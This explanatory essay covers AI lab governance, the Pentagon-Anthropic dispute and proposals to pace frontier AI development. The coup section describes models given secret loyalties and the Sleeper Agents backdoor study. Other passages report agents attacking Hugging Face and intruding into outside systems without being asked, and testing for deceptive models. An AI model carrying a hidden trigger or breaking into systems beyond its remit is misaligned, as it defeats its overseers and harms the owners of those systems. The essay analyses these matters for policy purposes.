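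In October 2025, OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Delaware's attorney general allowed the restructuring on conditions, one of which requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters. A foundation committee led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter can stop the release of a model.

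The weakness of this arrangement is that the overseers are mostly the people they oversee. When it began, Altman and every other member of the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board.

Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the restructuring, a stake that later funding has diluted, and has rights to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue would end once OpenAI reached AGI. Because OpenAI could otherwise have ended the payments by declaring that it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts had to verify any such claim. The payments no longer depend on AGI, so no panel has to check a claim like Brockman's that OpenAI has already reached it.

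Anthropic's structure is the most complicated. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, and on paper they elect four of the seven directors. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* explains that the fourth seat is less secure because the board's nominating committee must consent to the trust's nominee, and the founders are expected to control that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is on it. Anthropic can put her there because Nasdaq exempts "controlled companies" from the rule that such committees be independent.

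NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei on its own. Dismissing him would take a majority of the board, normally four directors. The trust's three secure directors would need a fourth vote, either from the director whom the founders' committee had accepted or from one of the three whom shareholders elect. The founders decide those shareholder elections because they hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes. Zvi also concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

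The founders do check one another. Each has one vote on how to use the special share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of the others could outvote Dario Amodei. Nobody at Meta could outvote Zuckerberg. But all seven founders have worked together since they were at OpenAI, and two of them are siblings.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which legally protects its directors if they choose safety over profit but doesn't require them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders, not the general public, can sue such a company for neglecting its public purpose. If the company is listed, they must own at least 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

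A stock market listing should at least make Anthropic disclose more. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted by La Nación, thinks this pressure to disclose could matter as much as the trust. But companies can still choose what to emphasize. In Zvi's reading, the prospectus mentions the danger of extinction only briefly and plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety.

### OpenAI's board crisis

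On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors had no duty to increase profits and clearly had the legal power to dismiss him, but five days later he was chief executive again. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes the pressure on the board from Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many of these employees held valuable shares in OpenAI. Of the four directors who had voted to fire Altman, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

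The crisis is an imperfect test of a safety board, because the directors never said that Altman had done something dangerous. If they had shown the staff evidence of a serious risk, more employees might have supported them. Still, it shows that a board with full legal authority can lose if employees and investors would rather follow the chief executive.

Anthropic's investors and customers immediately asked whether the same thing could happen there, and its general counsel told them it couldn't. A spokesperson said the trust had no power to remove the chief executive or any other employee, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. This makes Anthropic a steadier investment, but partly because its overseers have less power than OpenAI's had.

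### A workforce that can't refuse

OpenAI's staff could reverse the board's decision because the company couldn't function without them. If AI systems did most of their work, a threat to resign would matter much less. The staff used their power to bring a leader back, but they could also have used it to stop one.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this reasoning to whole countries. Like Aschenbrenner, they fear that rulers will no longer need people who might refuse orders, but they extend this fear to a small group inside an AI company.

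The simplest danger they describe is a workforce of AI systems that obey a company's chief executive or a head of state, even when the orders are illegal. An insider could also give a model a secret loyalty, training it to behave normally but serve the insider when it mattered. Because models increasingly help build their successors, the loyalty might pass to later generations, including systems that the military buys. The leaders of the most advanced project could also keep its best abilities in hacking, weapons design and strategy for themselves, so that nobody else could resist them.

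Some evidence suggests that secret loyalties are technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. Companies also don't always control who changes their models. In May 2025 xAI's Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions. That change was crude and people noticed it within hours, so it is better evidence of weak internal controls than of a working method for a coup.

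The argument depends on several things that may not happen. AI would have to replace people in armies and ministries as well as in research, and an AI company has no army of its own. Davidson and colleagues answer that armed forces will probably adopt AI themselves, which could give whoever controls the systems a way to gain military power. The leader's rivals would also have to be too weak to expose or resist the plot. Today's short leads make this less likely, unless progress becomes so fast that a lead of a few weeks is enough. A conspirator would also need AI that reliably obeys, and researchers still can't guarantee that. If it didn't obey, the plot might fail, but the AI could endanger everyone.

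Part of the argument does not depend on a sudden coup. An elected government could lawfully replace thousands of officials with AI systems to save money, and only later discover that nobody was left who might object to an illegal order. Davidson and colleagues want developers to make their systems refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the strongest AI capabilities. Open weights would spread access further, but wider access carries risks.

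### One Western project or several?

Concentration also has advantages. A regulator can inspect five companies more thoroughly than fifty, and five can more easily agree to slow down. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe rises with each added lab. Some people would therefore merge the leading Western efforts into one, probably under government control. Aschenbrenner expected something like this, and a commission that advises Congress recommended a government program in 2024.

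The case for merging is that American labs would stop racing one another. They could pool their chips, which might lengthen the lead over China, and the government could protect one set of model weights better than five. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, fewer teams usually means less danger, but some danger would remain because China would still be competing.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) argued tentatively against merging Western AGI projects into one. They thought the effect on racing was unclear, since a single American project might alarm China into speeding up. They were also unsure about the effect on security, because the government would help protect the project but foreign spies would try harder to get in. They decided against a merger because of its effect on power. A single project would have no domestic rival with comparable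 AI, so customers, courts and other parts of the government would depend on whatever access its leaders allowed.

Much of the disagreement comes from which disaster people fear most. Those who mainly fear losing control of AI will want fewer companies racing, while those who mainly fear a takeover by people will want more than one. A shared legal limit on the pace of development seems to address both fears better than a merger, because the labs would stop racing, as in Gan's model, but remain separate companies that can watch one another. A merger might be easier to enforce, though, since the government would not have to catch three companies cheating.

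### The Pentagon against Anthropic

The sharpest conflict so far between an AI company and the American state began with a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The military was already using Anthropic's model, Claude, in classified systems. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that the military used it in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon then asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

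After talks broke down in February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk. He issued the formal decision four days later, on 3 March, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government normally uses this label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. The label bars the Pentagon from using Claude and contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but other federal agencies can still buy it.

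Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had violated the First Amendment by making an example of a critic. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under the other law by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic probably had "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Since Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the majority found it reasonable to fear that the company might change the model to block operations the Pentagon considered authorized.

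This is close to the fear of secret loyalties, in this case to the company that supplies the system. An army can't safely depend on a system that might act in its supplier's interests instead of the army's. But Anthropic had announced its limits openly, and the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). An open refusal, unlike a hidden one, lets the customer find another supplier before anything goes wrong.

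Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. They argued that Hegseth had decided first and found reasons later, and that no company could keep its safety promises if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" might lead to a blacklisting. On 18 November the administration opposed a rehearing (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) argued that the court's record made a rehearing likely.

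So far, the Pentagon has kept control of what it buys without gaining control of Anthropic's model. In September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It still raised $81.3 billion on 19 November in the largest initial public offering on record, and its shares closed 17% above the offer price. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on television that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026). That complaint is broader than the two uses Anthropic says it refused, and the two sides may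 still disagree about what the limits cover.

The Pentagon could accept this outcome because it had other suppliers. Contracts obtained through a lawsuit show that it also works closely with OpenAI, Google and xAI (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). OpenAI says its contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*). If that is accurate, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI similar to those for which it blacklisted Anthropic. Either the details differ in ways the public can't see, or Judge Lin was right that the department wanted to punish Anthropic.

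If there had been only one AGI developer, the government would have had to give in or force the company to comply. The government has stronger tools than a blacklist, as the June shutdown of Anthropic's models showed. In February, officials also reportedly threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry. A company that can hold out against one department that wants to buy its product would find it much harder to resist a government determined to take control of it.

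A good democratic objection to Anthropic's position is that voters can remove a president who misuses the army but have no say over the company's seven founders. The objection is weaker for domestic surveillance, because the law may lag behind what AI makes possible and officials could use that gap against voters. Legislation would be a better way to limit both uses than a contract, and OpenAI says it supports laws on the riskiest military uses.

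State governments can also act. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices on 16 November, Broadband Breakfast reports. OpenAI called the suit unfair. Unlike a shareholder's suit, this kind of case doesn't require the plaintiff to own shares in the company.

### Do safety rules protect the incumbents?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry turns the rules meant to control it to its own advantage. Complying with rules often involves fixed costs, such as a legal department or a set of tests, which a large company can spread over far more revenue than a small one. A lab that is already ahead might therefore welcome rules that annoy it if they would ruin its challengers.

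Supporters of regulation reply that the rules can exempt small companies. The main duties in California's law apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10^26 calculations. Testing is also cheap compared with computing. If an outside test cost $50 million, a deliberately high figure, it would equal about 0.07% of the payments Anthropic has to make within a year. Any company that can afford to compete at the frontier can afford that test, and the price of chips is a far bigger barrier to newcomers.

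The incumbents don't all want the same rules, either. Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the first backers of a political fund, announced in 2025 with more than $100 million, that opposes strict state regulation of AI. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. Lobbying against rules can also be capture, and a company that wants to release models faster has as much money at stake as one that wants to burden its rivals with rules.

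Sacks's charge is more convincing for some rules than for others. A requirement to publish a safety framework costs little and keeps almost nobody out. Mandatory tests that strong open models can't pass would help Anthropic, whatever its motives. A long approval process would hurt a newcomer with one model and large debts more than it would hurt Google. Who pays for the testers and who chooses the tests therefore matter more than whether an incumbent supports testing.

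## Can the rivals agree to slow down?

By early December 2026, the leading American labs had promised to let outsiders check their safety work, but they had not agreed on any limit on how fast they improve their models. The United States and China had not agreed on one either. OpenAI and Anthropic had each slowed some of their work, mostly for weeks at a time, but both kept releasing stronger models.

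Most of the lab leaders' proposals are for pacing, which means slowing gains in AI capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. The leaders disagree about who would set the pace and who would check that everyone keeps to it.

### From a standards body to the White House Accord

The standards body that Hassabis proposed in July would work somewhat like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. The new body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough on them would count as frontier-class. The developer would hand that model over up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Labs would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests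 had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Hassabis also wants the testers to eventually write secret tests, because a lab can train a model for a test it has seen.

The body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs "if deemed necessary", but Hassabis does not say what would make it necessary. Testers would have at most thirty days, so the plan's effectiveness depends heavily on what happens if they need longer. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar weakness in another plan, which would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test every frontier model before release. The center could not block a release, and developers could proceed once the deadline passed, so if the center had too few staff, models would be released untested.

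In the same month, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei linked to the letter when he adopted the phrase in September.

Also in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. Anthropic and Meta also had incidents over the summer in which models got into outside systems.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He compares learning from those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because he feared that within six to 12 months a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over much of the internet.

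On 12 September he proposed a three-step plan. First, every frontier lab would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the lab keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which is the only one a lab can take alone.

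Altman, Musk and Hassabis all agreed with the plan within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). OpenAI later promised to admit evaluators too. But their praise didn't oblige anyone to slow down.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company runs controls on what its models can do and whether they break into other systems. An internal team and an independent auditor each check that the controls work. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The signatories also promised to meet to set common standards, and conceded that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and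 Industry Leaders*, 2026).

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common auditor or single testing method. A company could therefore pick a lenient auditor. Anthropic's June framework tried to prevent this with a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, according to The Decoder.

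The accord gave the labs a common list of precautions, but nothing in its four layers limits the pace of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up Trump's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### Anthropic's five principles

Amodei went further on 30 November, with an outline for a law. It has five principles, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out in full:

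1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model, start using one internally or release one. They would also disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would test and audit the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every frontier lab would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A lab would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and an agency could extend the wait.
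5. The government could stop the training or use of a model that reached a certain level of capability without safety and security to match.

These rules would cover models that a lab keeps for its own research, which tests before release would miss. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he would let companies be held liable for negligence even if they had followed the rules.

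The waiting period is the newest part. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor with no human involvement or understanding. He says AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. Waiting would give people time to study each new model before it helps build another.

A lab could keep using its older model during the wait, so it would lose only part of that time. If the new model would let the lab do research 25% faster, 14 days of work with the old model would equal 11.2 days with the new one, a loss of 2.8 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the lab would lose 7 days in a 14-day wait and 37.5 days in a 75-day wait. The rule sets a lab back more as AI contributes more to research, which is when Amodei thinks slowing down matters most.

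Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that a rule requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's version applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a lab might avoid it by making many improvements that are each too small to count.

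The power to block models has drawn objections from opposite directions. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, complained that Amodei writes a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes that a reasonable worry. To address it, Amodei proposes a well-defined procedure that would rule out arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any procedure could avoid disputed judgments, because nobody yet knows how to measure the models' risks well. He supports the power anyway, since the alternative is to trust companies to judge the risks of their own products.

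Lifland would rather cap the compute that labs may spend on AI research. Inspectors can check such a cap by counting chips, without having to argue about whether a model is safe enough. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes another option, a limit on estimated risk, such as less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. This would reward a lab for choosing safer methods, but the estimates are subjective. A company that stayed at 1% every month for a year would also run a total risk of about 11%.

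### OpenAI's limit on perplexity

OpenAI's proposal, published hours after Amodei's, relies on agreement between labs instead of law. Its main metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token. Suppose a model gave the next three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The cube root of their product, 1/64, is 1/4, which is the typical probability the model gave the right token. Its perplexity is the inverse, 4. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

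Jakub Pachocki made the case for this measure on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later OpenAI model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.5 to 2.1. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, a perplexity of about 2, but he doesn't know what they will be.

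He wants labs to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be replacing today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he has not proposed a number or a date. He thinks that AI could produce a rush of advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that safety research probably won't keep up.

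A limit on perplexity would catch advances that come from getting more out of the same chips, which a limit on compute would miss. For that reason, someone at METR quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought perplexity was a better basis for pacing than compute alone.

But one lab's score is hard to compare with another's, because perplexity is an average per token and labs divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving the whole passage a log-probability of −200. If one lab's system splits the passage into 250 tokens, its model's log-perplexity is 200/250, or 0.8. If the other's splits it into 200 longer tokens, its model's log-perplexity is 1.0. That difference comes only from how the text was split, yet it is almost as large as OpenAI's whole improvement since GPT-3.5.

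Dividing by the number of characters would solve this problem. The choice of text is a harder one, because some text is easier to predict and models do better on text like their training data. OpenAI tested its models on its own internal code, so outsiders can't reproduce the scores, and a rival's model would be at a disadvantage on the same test. A neutral tester with a secret collection of texts could compare models more fairly, if every lab gave the tester access to its unfinished models.

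Even with a perfect comparison, a lab at the limit could keep improving its models by training them to reason better. Pachocki concedes that written-out reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. OpenAI wants to use other tests alongside perplexity, and those tests would have to detect these gains. Perplexity also has a lowest possible score, which nobody knows. Near it, a tiny improvement in perplexity could mean a large gain in ability, so a small mistake in setting the limit could matter a lot.

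OpenAI argues that common standards would keep careful developers from falling behind, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. It also says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards, NDTV Profit reports. A shared limit would help only if each lab could trust the others to respect it, and OpenAI doesn't name anyone to check that they do. OpenAI's plan could fit with Amodei's. His fifth principle requires some measure of capability, and he welcomed perplexity as a step towards one, according to Diario TI. OpenAI's plan includes a measure but no way to enforce a limit.

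### What the labs have given up so far

Meanwhile, two labs have slowed some of their work on their own. The table lists the main cases from 2026.

| Restraint | Known or estimated cost | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June | "A significant chunk" of a lead of several months, according to Amodei | That the model was not on general sale |
| OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September | A "real competitive cost", according to OpenAI | Very little |
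| OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Not disclosed | That it was not released |
| Anthropic moved pretraining of its next model from November to January | At least six weeks for that model; two or three days for dangerous capabilities, by Lifland's estimate | A related statement in its prospectus |
| Anthropic began a trial of a 14-day wait before using new models in capability research | Two to four weeks if it keeps the rule throughout takeoff, by Lifland's estimate | Very little so far |

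OpenAI had also paused some frontier training in August, as The Free Press Journal reported.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's estimate is much smaller because only the pretraining run is delayed. Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research, so the run may use better methods than it would have in November. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay. Both figures could be about right because they measure different things. A top model usually stays in first place for only a little longer than six weeks, so Anthropic could lose customers even if the delay does little to postpone dangerous AI.

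The time may be more useful for what Anthropic does with it. Anthropic says it has moved dozens of engineers and researchers to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. It says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

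Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that no outsider saw the original schedule. Still, there is some evidence that the delay is real. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, said the company had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft, and that safety measures might slow it down relative to competitors. False statements in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, so the prospectus is better evidence than a blog post.

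The labs kept releasing models much as before. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace. While it was preparing that release, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum before Anthropic's share sale, according to sources. Anthropic then released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI skipped GPT-6.1 Astra but released GPT-6.1 Sol in October and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker.

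Anthropic and OpenAI both said they meant to slow this work but not stop it, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). A company can delay its next model and still sell one it has already trained without contradicting itself. But each release brings in money for more chips and gives rivals a new score to beat. So far, the labs have been more willing to delay research that the public can't see than products that earn money. Mythos is the main exception, and by Amodei's account it was expensive.

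### Antitrust law

Amodei writes that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. The main difficulty is antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bars competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise among rivals to delay selling a better product looks a lot like such an agreement, even if they make it for good reasons.

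Safety is a difficult defense in an antitrust case. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price when they bid for work, and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because the law assumes that competition serves the public. An agreement on AI might fare better if it covered only safety tests, since courts often accept common technical standards. A shared limit on how capable models may become would be much riskier legally. Even if the current administration chose not to sue, state attorneys general could, and so could customers, who can claim three times their losses.

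OpenAI's plan is the most exposed to this problem, because the labs themselves would set the limits. Under Amodei's plan the law would set them, so the labs wouldn't need an agreement with one another. The labs can also lobby together for such a law without breaking antitrust rules. Congress could instead exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements for national defense and gives participating companies a legal defense against antitrust suits. Antitrust law is therefore a serious obstacle only to a deal that lacks government support.

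### Checking that everyone has slowed down

A lab that honors an agreement to slow down while its rivals cheat would fall behind and gain nothing. Satellite images can show where a data center is, but not whether its chips are serving customers or training a new model. Checking that requires someone inside the data center.

Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Outsiders need figures like this to set a sensible speed limit, and without METR they would have only the company's own estimate.

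But the evaluators' access may be narrower than Amodei promised. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators as much access as an employee has, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets and such access is expensive and annoying to arrange. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but they have the legal power to inspect a bank that objects, while METR works at Anthropic by invitation. That is why Amodei's third principle would make access compulsory.

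Some rules would also be easier to check than others. An evaluator with access to computing records could see whether a training run began in November or January. The 14-day wait would be harder to check, because Anthropic exempts alignment and security research and decides for itself which work qualifies. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could qualify and also make the model more useful.

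Written reports are even weaker. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk assessments but doubts that anyone could write a requirement that an unwilling company couldn't evade. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another as its real policy.

### The labs that might refuse

Mark Zuckerberg seems the most likely of the American leaders to refuse an agreement to slow down. He described the White House Accord as "a significant positive step", but it doesn't call for a slowdown. In his August essay, he warned against even a month's delay.

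The other companies could probably slow down for a while without Meta. In June, Meta's best model was 6.7 points behind OpenAI's on Epoch's index, a gap of nearly six months at the recent rate of progress. A short slowdown among the leaders would narrow that gap without putting Meta ahead. Google's participation matters more, because its best model is close enough to take first place within weeks. Hassabis has endorsed pacing and proposed a body that could coordinate it, but Google's autumn releases show no obvious sign of restraint.

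Musk is hard to predict. In June, Scientific American quoted a skeptic who said Musk "would never slow down". Three months later, Musk supported Amodei's call to slow down. He also earns a great deal from renting computers to Anthropic.

Partial restraint can still help, because in Gan's model, when one lab slows down, the others do too. But most of the benefit comes from a rule that binds every lab. Within the United States, a law could do that whether or not Zuckerberg agreed.

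### Trump and Congress

Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Republicans in Congress have mostly followed him, and federal legislation has stalled, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January, and their leaders have called for a bill. Trump could veto it, and an override would take two-thirds of each chamber, so a law before 2029 would need his consent or many Republican votes.

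His position isn't entirely fixed. He signed an accord that mentions possibly turning its steps into law, and a more serious accident than the one at Hugging Face could change the politics quickly. But a law based on the accord would not limit the pace of development.

As of early December, Amodei's five principles were an outline that had not been drafted as a bill. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a much stricter law that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The measures closest to passing were the three chip bills headed for the annual defense bill. Amodei supports all three, which would slow Chinese labs but not American ones.

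### Suspicion about the share sale

Amodei's appeals have often coincided with Anthropic's efforts to raise money. The company called for a conditional pause in June, days after it confidentially filed to sell shares, according to Scientific American. Amodei proposed pacing in September, two months before the sale, and published his five principles 11 days after trading began. The shares had fallen below their offer price the week before he published the principles. They rose about 7% when the market opened on the day of publication, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

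Critics see this as a sales pitch, because a company that says its product is almost too powerful to build is also telling investors that the product is valuable. Trent argues that slowing frontier development would protect the companies already at the frontier. Even before the share sale, critics had accused Anthropic of wanting rules to keep out competitors.

The dates are weaker evidence than they look. Anthropic spent most of 2026 either raising money or preparing to, so almost any announcement would have fallen close to a financial event. Tech Trenches, though hostile, points out that index funds had to buy the shares on 30 November because MSCI was adding them to its indexes, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the essay. Anthropic also disclosed its training delay, and that the delay could reduce its revenue, before investors bought the shares.

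A company's releases are better evidence of its priorities than the dates of its essays. Anthropic released two new models ten days before a record share sale. It may have judged them safe, but the decision was also very convenient. The proposed law would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals, and lawmakers can judge it without knowing why Amodei supports it.

### Those who want to stop

Many critics think pacing concedes too much. On the day of Anthropic's market debut, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company in September, spoke to them. A few days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab.

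Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would have American labs resume as slowly as they could without losing.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI's benefits are too great to give up, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause that included every country. If he would, he and Lifland disagree mostly about whether China would join; otherwise, his objection is more about AI's benefits and his confidence in safety research.

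They also disagree about how much time that research needs. Amodei's extra year or two is more than the current American lead allows. Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, so on his view a slowdown in the United States alone could not last long enough.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

When Trump hosted Xi in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. Amodei welcomed both. The hotline is the clearest public result so far. The two countries' AI dialogue, as Bessent described it in November, included no promise by either government to slow down.

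Amodei's program makes a larger agreement harder in one way. He asks China to cooperate on safety while supporting bills that would deny it chips, and he says openly that democracies must stay ahead. The Decoder compared his June essay to a "Cold War playbook", and Chinese officials could easily see a request to slow down as another attempt to hold their country back. An offer that limited both sides equally would be more credible, but the country in the lead would give up more by accepting it.

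The Cold War also produced agreements between governments that deeply distrusted each other. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first treaty limiting nuclear tests a few weeks later. Both had just seen how a war might start by accident. Xi has said that AI must always remain under human control, so the two governments share at least one stated aim. If American AI agents escaped and attacked Chinese computers, the new hotline would let Washington explain that the attack was an accident, but it would not let Beijing check whether an American lab had stopped training its next model.
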